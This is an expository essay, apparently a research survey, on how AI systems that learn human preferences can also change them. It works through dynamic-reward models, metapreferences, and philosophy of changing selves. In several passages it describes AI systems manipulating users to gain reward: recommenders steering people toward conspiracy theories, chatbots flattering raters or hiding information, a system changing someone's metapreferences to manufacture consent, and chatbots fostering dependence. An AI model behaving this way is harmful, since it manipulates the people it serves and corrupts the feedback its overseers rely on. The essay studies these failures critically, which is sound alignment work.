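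No published system appears to do all this. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) comes close in one respect, in giving metapreferences a separate role from rewards. The system it describes estimates a person's well-being from behaviour, feedback and language, and tries to improve it. Metapreferences limit how the system may do so, including how far it may change what the person wants or believes. The learner sketched above would also have to work out when the person's view of those limits had changed.

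## When the system that learns preferences also changes them

The algorithms above track changes in a person's preferences, but an assistant that acts on what it has learned can also cause those changes.

Suppose the smoker has been cutting down, and smokes on 45% of evenings when there are cigarettes in the house. In one bad week she smokes on five evenings out of seven. Her assistant concludes that she would usually rather smoke, and starts leaving a packet on the table every evening. If the gap between her current rate and smoking every evening then shrinks by a tenth each week, she will smoke on 81% of evenings after ten weeks. The assistant's conclusion was wrong at first, but its actions have made it true, and her behaviour now supports it.

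A system that changes the preferences it is learning creates a feedback loop. It acts on its estimate of what a person wants, its actions change the person, and it then learns from their changed behaviour. Ashton and Franklin point out that when a recommender keeps retraining in this way, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about its users, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. Training can also reward a recommender for making its users more predictable, because this improves its predictions.

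A system can change what people choose without changing their tastes. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) models a consumer who discovers her tastes only by trying things, while a provider decides what to offer her. If the provider never offers her opera, neither will find out whether she likes it.

### A reward function for each state of mind

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal description of the loop. Reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how likely each next state is, and one reward function R. Their Dynamic Reward Markov decision process adds a set Θ of states of mind that the person could be in:

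(S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

Here θ covers anything about the person that affects how she rates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule is now T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so the system's action a affects both the next state of the world, s′, and the person's next state of mind, θ′. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows every reward function and how each action changes θ. The remaining problem is to decide which reward function the system should optimise.

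In their main example, a recommender can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist the next day. If it leaves him alone, he is his ordinary self. He rates the two actions as follows:

| | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each version of Bob applies his ratings to every day, including days when he is the other version. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, which Carroll and colleagues call a "normatively ambiguous" case.

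### Scoring the same three days

Suppose that Bob starts as his ordinary self and the recommender runs for three days. The table gives the total score of two plans under seven of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Never show | Always show | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 | Never |
| Real-time | Bob's on each day | 30 | 100 | Always |
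| Final | Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 | Always |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | 30 | −300 | Never |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's on each day, if the system leaves his state of mind as it would have been | 30 | Not allowed | Never |
| Myopic | Bob's today, ignoring later days | 10 | −100 | Never |
| Privileged | Those of whichever Bob the designer picks | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 | Depends on the choice |

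The real-time objective rewards a system for making people easier to please. Showing him the theories loses 100 on the first day and gains 100 on each later day. Over two days, that would score only 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a class of cases where the change is irreversible, a system with this objective will always cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the change raises the long-run average reward. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

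A defender of the real-time objective might reply that if ordinary Bob hated the prospect so much, he should have rated it lower than −100. He would need a rating below −170 to protect himself for three days, and below −8,900 for 100 days. Carroll and colleagues answer that this amounts to strategic voting. If ordinary Bob may adjust his ratings to get his way, so may the conspiracy theorist, and their ratings would escalate without end.

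They also give an example in which the real-time objective favours influencing a person who would rather be left alone, both before and after she is influenced. Suppose she rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she rates being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. Over three days, a real-time system scores only 15 by leaving her alone, but 45 by influencing her on the first two days and leaving her alone on the third.

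Becker's approach has this problem too. An assistant that maximises the sum of the fixed function r(c, S) over time is using the real-time objective, so it has a reason to change the woman's stock of past smoking, S, whenever that raises the total. She might not approve of what the assistant does to her, even though the function is stable.

The final objective gives a system even more freedom, because only the person's last preferences count. Even when planning for a single day, the system would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because he would rate that day at 100 afterwards, compared with 10 if left alone. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to chatbot training, because people compare answers after reading them. A chatbot can then do well by flattering its readers or hiding information from them.

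The initial objective protects Bob only if the system meets him before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it meets him afterwards, it will keep showing him the theories, and if he returned to his ordinary self, it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". The initial objective can also push people away from their starting preferences. In an example they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

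The natural shifts objective avoids freezing Bob's preferences, because it follows the changes he would have undergone anyway. But it would still make Derek a poet, since he would have kept his ambition if left alone. The constrained objective prevents this by ruling out any influence on Derek's state of mind, but it would also rule out a tutor making a pupil keener on mathematics.

A myopic system ignores the future, so it gains nothing from changing people to make them easier to please later, but it may still change them. Clickbait, for example, attracts clicks but makes readers distrust the site later, and YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid this. A system can also look myopic when it isn't. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by the predicted length of the user's whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a system like this retrains often enough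 on accurate data, it ends up with the same policy as one that plans for the whole session.

### No worse than doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues' eighth objective avoids choosing between the versions of a person. A policy π is "unambiguously desirable" if every reward function that she could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward by the standards of θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve by the standards of one θ without making it worse by those of another. Carroll and colleagues call this objective ParetoUD.

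In Bob's case, showing conspiracy theories on k of the three days is worth 30 − 110k to ordinary Bob and −300 + 200k to the conspiracy theorist. Ordinary Bob therefore rejects every plan except k = 0. The conspiracy theorist would much prefer k = 3, but k = 0 passes the test automatically because it is the inaction baseline against which plans are compared.

This is why applying the criterion so often means doing nothing. Every version of a person that the system could bring about has a veto, so the more ways people can change, the more vetoes there are. An assistant could not help the smoker quit if there were even one state of mind in which she would rather have been left alone. Carroll and colleagues accept that the criterion is very conservative and suggest that if no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

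The criterion doesn't always recommend inaction. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both prefer either one to staying stuck, and so does Taylor now. A system that follows the criterion would therefore encourage one career or the other. This case is a counterexample to the claim in *Constructive Alignment* that inaction always meets the full criterion.

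Doing nothing can also be hard to define. A news feed has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues call their choice of ordinary news as the default "somewhat arbitrary".

### Same numbers, opposite verdicts

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and lying on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she is energised, she rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

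Many people would approve of the trainer but not of what the recommender does to Bob. A rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it can't match that judgment. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't explicitly express a preference about being influenced, and suggest having reward functions also assign values to changes from one reward function to another.

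Ashton and Franklin had argued in 2022 that only metapreferences can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Their guilty pleasures and guilty hatreds are two of four cases:

| | Likes it | Dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having this preference | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having this preference | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Bob starts with a righteous hatred of conspiracy theories, since he dislikes them and is glad he does. Diana starts out hating exercise, and hers is a guilty hatred if she wishes she enjoyed it. Both may end up with a righteous pleasure, enjoying what they once hated and being glad they do. The difference between them is in their initial metapreferences, which a system would miss if it questioned them only afterwards.

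Ashton and Franklin criticise earlier proposals that would penalise a recommender for causing "unnatural" changes in users' preferences, or make it serve the preferences they would have had without it. Such a recommender might refuse to help someone who wants to learn to like mushrooms. Ashton and Franklin count this as a harm too, because it could trap people with preferences they don't want.

One proposal is for a recommender to ask for consent before it shows something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. It could also show the user the preferences it has inferred. If it has inferred that she loves 1970s musicals and she disagrees, it can treat her recent viewing as an anomaly.

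*New year, new research agenda post*, an essay on learning human values, argues that when we call an influence manipulative, we reject some of the preferences that people's behaviour reveals. If a system's designers assume that nobody can be manipulated, the system will treat high ratings for a deception as evidence that people love being deceived.

Franklin and colleagues also caution that a weak metapreference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. If Diana only vaguely wishes she were sporty, that hardly justifies hourly nudges she hates.

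### How the change comes about

Diana might also object to the trainer's methods. She may have a preference-change preference for coming to love exercise by running with a friend rather than by seeing pictures that make her ashamed of her body.

Franklin and colleagues use such preferences to separate permissible change from manipulation. They cite the argument that subliminal influence is wrong because people can't understand why they have the resulting preferences. On this account, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable, but manipulation and induced addiction are not. Ashton and Franklin add that manipulation need not be hidden. Someone may know exactly how a video feed keeps her watching and still be manipulated by it.

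A system that respected these preferences would need to detect which of its actions had changed a person, and how. This is difficult because preferences and behaviour influence each other. Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour often comes first and creates the preference, so a feed that merely makes a video easy to watch may give someone a taste for videos like it.

### Getting approval by changing the metapreference

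Ashton and Franklin admit a weakness in their proposal. A recommender that had to respect a user's metapreferences could change those first, and then change her other preferences with her approval. They leave open how easy this would be.

Bob's recommender might start by showing him a month of true stories about people who were right to distrust experts. None of the stories is a conspiracy theory, and he still dislikes conspiracy theories, but he begins to wish he were less trusting. He used to think his hatred of them was righteous, and now he feels guilty about it. When the system then asks whether he would like to see material that may make him more suspicious, he says yes, and from then on his record looks just like Diana's.

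The system could ask for his consent to changes in his metapreferences as well. But he would decide according to some higher-order preference, which the system might already have influenced. Relying on consent is also a problem when the changes come in small steps. The music lover in Bernheim and colleagues' theory, who moved on to opera, preferred each change by the standards she held at the time, but at the start she would have rejected the final result.

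Another remedy is to use only the metapreference Bob had before he met the system. This would protect him here, but it applies the initial objective to metapreferences and risks the same lock-in. If he later had good reasons to become less trusting, the system would still treat him as someone who didn't want to.

### Governing preferences as a changing state

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran assume that AI systems will influence preferences and ask how to govern that influence. Their model has a preference state with four layers: short-term wants, goals that serve other ends, a sense of identity, and values. It keeps beliefs in a separate state, whereas Carroll and colleagues combine them with preferences in θ. It also separates the AI system's actions from how designers present the system, since a layout or a default setting can change people too.

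The system may pursue a person's well-being only within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** It should not create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences.
- **Reflective endorsement.** She should not be too dissatisfied with the whole course of events when she looks back from the end.
- **Bounded influence.** It may move her preferences only so far from where they would have been under some baseline.
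- **Epistemic integrity.** It should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Kanwal and Tran call these constraints "meta-preferences", but designers place them on the system, and the person whose preferences it learns may not share any of them.

The endorsement constraint has the form

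D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preference state at the end, D measures her dissatisfaction by the standards of θ_T, and ε is how much dissatisfaction is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of D open. One simple choice is the difference between the score of the best possible plan and the score of what happened, both by the final ratings. Applied to Bob's three days, it gives:

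| Plan | Bob at the end | Score by his final ratings | Best possible score | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | Ordinary | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always show | Conspiracy theorist | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Show on day 1 only | Ordinary | −80 | 30 | 110 |

The constraint penalises the system for turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist only if he later recovers, so it does not prevent the change. It has the same flaw as the final objective. It also does not stop a system that shifts the metapreference first, because such a system produces the approval that the constraint requires.

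The other constraints could still stop the system. If we count ordinary Bob as 0 and the conspiracy theorist as 1, always showing him the theories puts him a distance of 1 from the baseline on the second day, on the third day and at the end, for a total of 3. A limit of 2 on total influence would rule this plan out, but it would also rule out Diana's trainer, which has the same total. This is Ashton and Franklin's objection to measuring influence without asking whether the person wants it.

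Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how quickly preferences change. But as written, their formula limits the distance from the baseline at each moment, so it allows a sudden jump if the jump is small enough. They acknowledge another problem in the smoker's case. If the baseline is no intervention and she would have remained addicted, the limit restricts how much the system may help her quit. They accept that intervention may be justified in such cases.

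Epistemic integrity works better for Bob, because conspiracy theories usually include false claims. It would not stop a system from giving him a taste for flattery while leaving his beliefs accurate.

A stricter condition would require the person to approve of a change both before and after it. Bob's change would fail because he was glad to dislike conspiracy theories. Diana's would pass if she already wished she enjoyed exercise. She would have to make the first judgement before the system could influence her metapreference, which may be impossible if she has used the assistant since childhood. The condition would also rule out changes that people learn to value only after going through them.

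### Do chatbots change what people want?

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether talking to a chatbot affects whom people want to talk to next. In two experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to share it with a person or a chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, so many did not get their choice. The final sample was 944 people, 529 of whom talked to a chatbot (GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6).

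Participants rated the chatbot's support above a person's only if they had chosen the chatbot. But talking to a chatbot made them more willing to choose one in future, whichever they had originally wanted. The researchers also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal. In the open-ended conversations, people who were already warming to the chatbot may have been the ones who opened up.

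A change of belief could explain much of this. Before any conversation, people expected a human listener to be more supportive than a chatbot, by 0.79 points on average, but also more judgemental, by 1.32 points. Suppose a woman wants a listener who is supportive and non-judgemental. If she finds the chatbot more supportive than she expected, she will choose it more often, though she still wants the same things from a conversation. Shi and colleagues asked about these qualities before and after the conversation, so their data can be checked for such a change in belief. A system that had only her choices as data could not make this check.

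*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) provides stronger evidence of a change in what people want. The researchers used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity, to control how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. They ran randomised trials in which people used the chatbot repeatedly. Relationship-seeking versions increased people's demand for future companionship and their distress at separation, even though people came to feel less understood by the chatbot. Feeling better understood therefore can't explain the greater demand. The researchers compare this to addiction, where someone can want a drug more while liking it less.

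Attachment and engagement were both highest at a moderate setting of 0.5, and users liked the chatbot less at 1. A developer who tuned a chatbot only for engagement could therefore end up near the setting that produces the most attachment.

A lasting change in behaviour can come from the recommender rather than from a change in people's preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommender, which had learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and changed what it showed them. Users could have clicked more because their feed was different, even if their tastes hadn't changed. One way to check would be to give everyone the same feed afterwards and see whether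 the difference in engagement remained.

An experiment would also have to measure metapreferences to show whether people welcome such changes. Researchers could ask participants before their first conversation whether they would like to become someone who prefers to confide in a chatbot, and ask again a month later. If many said no at first and yes later, the conversations might have caused their approval. A comparison group that had not used the chatbot would show how many would have changed their minds anyway.

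## Which preferences to serve when the metapreference has changed

An assistant could have a complete record of someone's answers before and after a change and still not know which to act on. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young Russian nobleman of the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he asks her to promise never to do so, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later he has lost them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

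Suppose that she knows what he has wanted at every level:

| | At 25 | At 45 |
|---|---|---|
| What to do with the land | Give it away | Keep it |
| What he wants to want | To go on wanting to give it away | To go on wanting to keep it |
| What he thinks of such wishes | Admires people who hold on to their ideals | Admires people who outgrow them |

She has nothing left to learn about his preferences, but she still has to decide.

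Parfit contrasts this with a promise never to give someone cigarettes, even if he begs for them. We can refuse the smoker because addiction impairs his judgement, but the older Russian's judgement is sound. Most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from the promises they made to him. His wife can therefore consider herself still bound only if the man she made the promise to is, in some sense, no longer there to release her.

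Parfit thinks this makes sense if a person's survival is like a nation's. England after the Norman Conquest was continuous with the England before it in some ways and not in others, and once we know how, there is no further fact about whether it was the same nation. Memory, character and intention likewise connect the parts of a person's life more or less strongly, and where the connections are weak, we can speak of earlier and later selves. Parfit claims that this view makes the wife's loyalty to the younger man more plausible, but not that it proves her right.

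### The person as he is now

The simplest policy is to serve whatever the person prefers at the time. The man of 45 has to live with the result, and he has had 20 more years to think about it. This is surely right for most requests. For example, a woman who loved opera in her twenties but no longer does should not keep getting opera tickets.

The argument would be stronger if there were objective facts about what is worth wanting. A change of values would then be a change of opinion about those facts, and the latest opinion usually rests on the most evidence. New parents sometimes talk this way, saying that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers this view of values at length but finds it implausibly strong.

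The main objection to serving present preferences is that choices made now also affect people later, when their tastes may have changed. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a pension scheme offers Erik a free trip to a theme park when he is 90 if he pays in an extra £50 this month. He would love the rides now, but probably won't at 90. An assistant that judged the trip by his present tastes would tell him to pay. It would also help the young Russian tie up his land, then help him get it back when he is older.

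Serving the later self instead can also fail, because whichever option is chosen, the later self may prefer the other. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who has been planning to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would think the finished book poor and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, by which the book would have been good, and wish she had.

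Later approval can also come too easily to justify a choice. Deborah, another of Pettigrew's characters, has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40, and if she waits three months there will be no risk. But if she conceived now, she would come to love that child and prefer it to any other she might have had. She would then be glad she hadn't waited, but that is hardly a reason to conceive now. *Constructive Alignment* judges events from a later standpoint, but acknowledges that the verdict depends on which later time is used. The Russian, for example, might regret his gift at 45 and be proud of it at 80.

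### Weights for past and future selves

Pettigrew's own answer is to treat a person's selves as a group and combine their values. For each way her life might go, we take the utility that each of her selves in that life gives to it, multiply it by a weight, and add up the results:

value of a life = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + ..., where the weights α add up to 1

She then chooses the option with the highest expected value, using her present beliefs about what is likely to happen.

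His main example is Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. At present she gives the police job a utility of 3 and the conservation job 5, because she values conformity only a little more than directing her own work. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will give the job a 10. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay as they are. Suppose that she ignores her past selves, and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self 1 − α. Conservation is then worth 5 whatever α is, and the police job is worth

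3α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 7α

She should join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71. Her past self agreed with her present one, so if her past, present and future selves each get a weight of one third, the police job is worth (3 + 3 + 10)/3, or about 5.33. She should still join.

The best argument for weights is that several selves have a stake in the decision. *Choosing for changing selves I* compares a person's relation to her other selves to a moral duty. Her decision affects her future selves, and her past selves may have made sacrifices that put her where she is. The Russian's wife could use the rule to give weight to both men's preferences. If the younger man values giving the land away at 10, the older man values keeping it at 6, and each values the other option at 0, she should refuse to revoke the document when the younger man's weight is more than 3/8.

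These sums make sense only if all the selves measure utility on the same scale. Pettigrew compares mixing scales to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. If Aneri's 10 as a police officer is a 5 on her present scale, the police job is worth 5 − 2α and can never beat conservation. Her choices wouldn't reveal the right scale, for the same reason as in Hayashi's model.

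The selves may also disagree about the weights. The young Russian, who wants his wife to regard his older self as someone else, would give that self no weight. Parfit's degrees of connection suggest giving less weight to less closely connected selves, but this favours whichever self we measure from, the socialist at 25 or the landowner at 45.

Pettigrew also admits that the rule can give different results depending on how finely we describe the options. His remedy is to describe them in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. This would be very hard for a system that learns from behaviour, because some of those selves don't exist yet.

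### What he would want after reflection

Another approach is to serve the preferences a person would have if they were well informed and had thought carefully. IEAI (2026), a brief from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, gives two reasons to distrust actual preferences. People may be misinformed, and they may have adapted to bad circumstances, as when someone who has never been able to afford a doctor stops wanting one. Such theories have long had critics, some of whom worry that the theories invite unjustified paternalism, but *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* shows that they still have defenders.

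In the 2026 talk *Computing Human Ideal Preference, Breaking AI Feedback Loops*, AI researcher Tianyi Qiu proposes a way to compute such preferences. According to Qiu, standard methods often mistake passing or instrumental preferences, such as for money, for lasting ones, such as for well-being. Because these methods assume that both kinds stay fixed, they entrench passing preferences that the person would come to regret. Qiu instead aims for the state of belief and preference that is "maximally stable" after enough reflection and under Socratic counter-persuasion. Qiu says that this can be formalised and computed when training language-model assistants.

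Some evidence supports the concern about entrenchment. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and Chugh (2025) found sudden, lasting drops in diversity in records of GPT use after new versions came out, as one would expect if people and chatbots were reinforcing each other's views.

An assistant that followed Qiu's proposal might ask the Russian at 25 how the peasants would run the estate without capital, and at 45 whether he has become more realistic or only more comfortable. If he reached the same preferences from both starting points, that would be a good reason to serve them. But his socialism could survive every argument at 25 and his cynicism every argument at 45. The more stable view might then just be the one he held more stubbornly, as a bigot's views can be very stable because no argument moves him.

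In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner compares someone who keeps revising her preferences to water running downhill. The water may settle in a nearby lake, where she is recognisably herself but perhaps a little more consistent, or it may run all the way to the ocean, where many different people would end up and she keeps little of what she started with. The ocean is stable too, so a search for the most stable preferences could well lead there.

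Armstrong wants to avoid such long journeys. He points out that people can be persuaded to endorse almost anything in the right situation, so he would count only the preferences they form in reasonably ordinary situations. This keeps the result closer to the actual person, but somebody has to decide which situations are ordinary enough.

### Climbing to higher levels

When a person's metapreferences conflict, one might look for a higher-order preference to settle the matter. *Fred Smalkin has two questions* (2012), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, says we can usually assume, by a fixed-point theorem, that the series of preferences about preferences converges. A fixed point here would be a set of preferences that, at every level, the person prefers to have.

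*Universal recursive preference structures* (Pivato, 2024) shows that an endless series of this kind makes sense. It describes many possible "types" of person, each of which ranks combinations of an outcome and a type. For example, a woman might rank being a parent who loves parenthood above being a parent who resents it. Each type is therefore partly defined by how it ranks the types. Despite this apparent circularity, the hierarchy is well defined, because Pivato proves that there is a universal structure into which every other structure of this sort fits in exactly one way.

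His theorem doesn't imply that anybody's levels of preference agree. Pettigrew imagines someone who prefers to remain childless but wishes she preferred to be a parent. If she became a parent, she would prefer being one but wish she preferred to be childless, so she could follow her metapreferences back and forth forever. The Russian has the opposite problem, because he approves of himself at 25 and again at 45. He therefore has two fixed points, and a proof that there is at least one would not help his wife choose between them.

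Pettigrew adds that higher-order preferences often change along with lower-order ones, as the Russian's do. When they do, appealing to the higher-order preferences reproduces the same disagreement.

Even at a single moment, it is not clear that the higher-level preference should take priority. Pettigrew treats a conflict between levels as a kind of incoherence, which a person can remove by changing either one. Someone who watches *The X Factor* and wishes she preferred Handel could learn to love Handel, or she could drop the wish. She might even hate the snobbery behind the wish. The Marginal Revolution post makes a similar point, that wanting to listen to the Top 40 is not obviously worse than wishing to enjoy opera more.

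Some metapreferences seem clearly worse than the desires they condemn. A man whose father taught him to despise tenderness may love playing with his children and wish he didn't. If his assistant always put his metapreference first, it would help him become colder. A critic raised this kind of objection to Armstrong's plan to combine each person's preferences according to their own metapreferences, because many people seem to have terrible ones. Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give more weight to the preferences than to the metapreferences. He also wanted to guard against metapreferences that people hold confidently out of ignorance.

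This gives the right answer for the father, but the designer has to identify him as one of those cases, because that can't be inferred from his own metapreferences. Armstrong accepts that his method involves somewhat arbitrary choices. He aims for an adequate synthesis of a person's preferences and doubts there is a best one.

### Do final values ever change?

There would be less to decide if the Russian's deepest values had never changed. Perhaps he always wanted to do good, and only his beliefs about how to do it changed. Some people think every apparent change of values is like this. They argue that a person would not want to lose a value she holds for its own sake, because she would then do less to promote it, so anything she can happily give up must have been a means to something else.

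In *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) imagines Garry, who learns to love poetry. One could argue, as Stigler and Becker did about music, that Garry always wanted pleasure and has only found a better way to get it.

Ammann replies that this explains too much, because we can always invent a deeper value that stayed the same. The deeper the value, the less we can predict from it. Knowing that Garry wants pleasure does not help us predict whether he will take to jazz. The Russian's wish to do good is likewise compatible with both giving the land away and keeping it.

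Ammann also argues that values can develop in more than one direction. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may decide that only a strong state can keep the peace. If both outcomes were open, the adult's values were not already present in the child. Since nobody is born with a complete picture of the world, people sometimes face situations they have no view about. Ammann thinks they can form one only by changing their values.

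That last step doesn't follow, because someone who cared only about pleasure could judge a completely new situation by how pleasant it was, though few people seem to have a final value that simple. The stronger point is that a constant value, if there is one, may be too abstract to serve. Pettigrew considers the suggestion that Aneri has always valued getting what she prefers at the time. An assistant that served this value would pursue the real-time objective, and would send her into the police for the same reason it would show Bob conspiracy theories. It would also tell Pettigrew's Chinara not to write her novel. She badly wants to have written one but doesn't much like writing, and she will stop caring about the achievement once the book is finished. If she wrote it, she would never get what she preferred at the time, yet writing it seems perfectly reasonable.

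### Preferences about how one changes

An assistant could also follow the person's preference-change preferences. This works well for Pettigrew's Giang, who values only seriousness but would like to value frivolity a little more. He knows that spending more time with his friend Gail will gradually make his preferences match hers. He approves of both the result and the method, so an assistant can help him see more of her.

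This approach is attractive because it leaves room for people to grow without giving in to manipulation. Suppose the Russian lost his ideals after years of working with peasants who told him they didn't want the land. At 25 he might have accepted this as a fair test of his plan, so his wife would have some reason to release him. If rich neighbours had flattered him out of his ideals, she would have more reason to refuse. But preferences about change can also change. At 25 he asked her to protect his ideals whatever the cause of their loss, and at 45 he may be grateful to the neighbours for talking sense into him.

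In other cases there may be no earlier preference to consult. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses experiences that change people permanently and fundamentally, in ways that are hard to imagine beforehand. Ammann's examples include becoming a parent and nearly dying. Pettigrew, who spent over ten years wondering whether to adopt a child, had seen some of his friends come to value time with their children above time with their friends, so he could predict that the same might happen to him. But if Paul is right, a person can't learn from such a prediction what it would be like to have the new values. Someone who says at 30 that she would hate to put a child before her friends is judging a change she can't yet fully imagine. Her answer may not apply to the change that actually happens, and she can't give a better one in advance.

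People still pursue values they don't yet understand. Ammann describes the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of "aspiration", in which a person acts on a partial grasp of something good. For example, someone may want to appreciate fine cooking before she can taste what is special about it. Her metapreference points in a direction but doesn't specify where she will end up. An assistant could help her take one step at a time and ask her again after each. But small steps carry the same risk for her as for the music lover who moved on to opera.

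### Standards instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and once those preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what aligning a system with them would mean. The paper proposes that AI systems instead meet standards suited to their social roles. A system with a narrow task would follow criteria specific to that task, and a general-purpose assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in a standard should help negotiate it.

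A notary who held the Russian's document would follow the profession's rules on who could revoke it and how, without having to work out which self was the real one. The young man could have read those rules before he signed. A standard for AI assistants might require the assistant to wait a week when a user asks to lift a restriction she has placed on herself, then do as she asks if she still wants it. If the smoker had told her assistant not to order cigarettes, this rule would protect her from a midnight craving but let her change her mind. The assistant also couldn't lift the restriction within the week by changing what she wants.

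The people who write the standard still have to decide what a good assistant does for someone whose values have changed. They could tell it to serve present preferences, weigh the person's different selves or encourage reflection, but they would have to answer the same objections. Their own values may also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points to cultural drift, generational succession and sudden changes in circumstances, any of which could make an agreed standard look wrong a few decades later. And while waiting a week would deal with a craving, the Russian would still want his land afterwards, so the standard's writers would have to decide whether a promise to a man of 25 still counts when he is 45.
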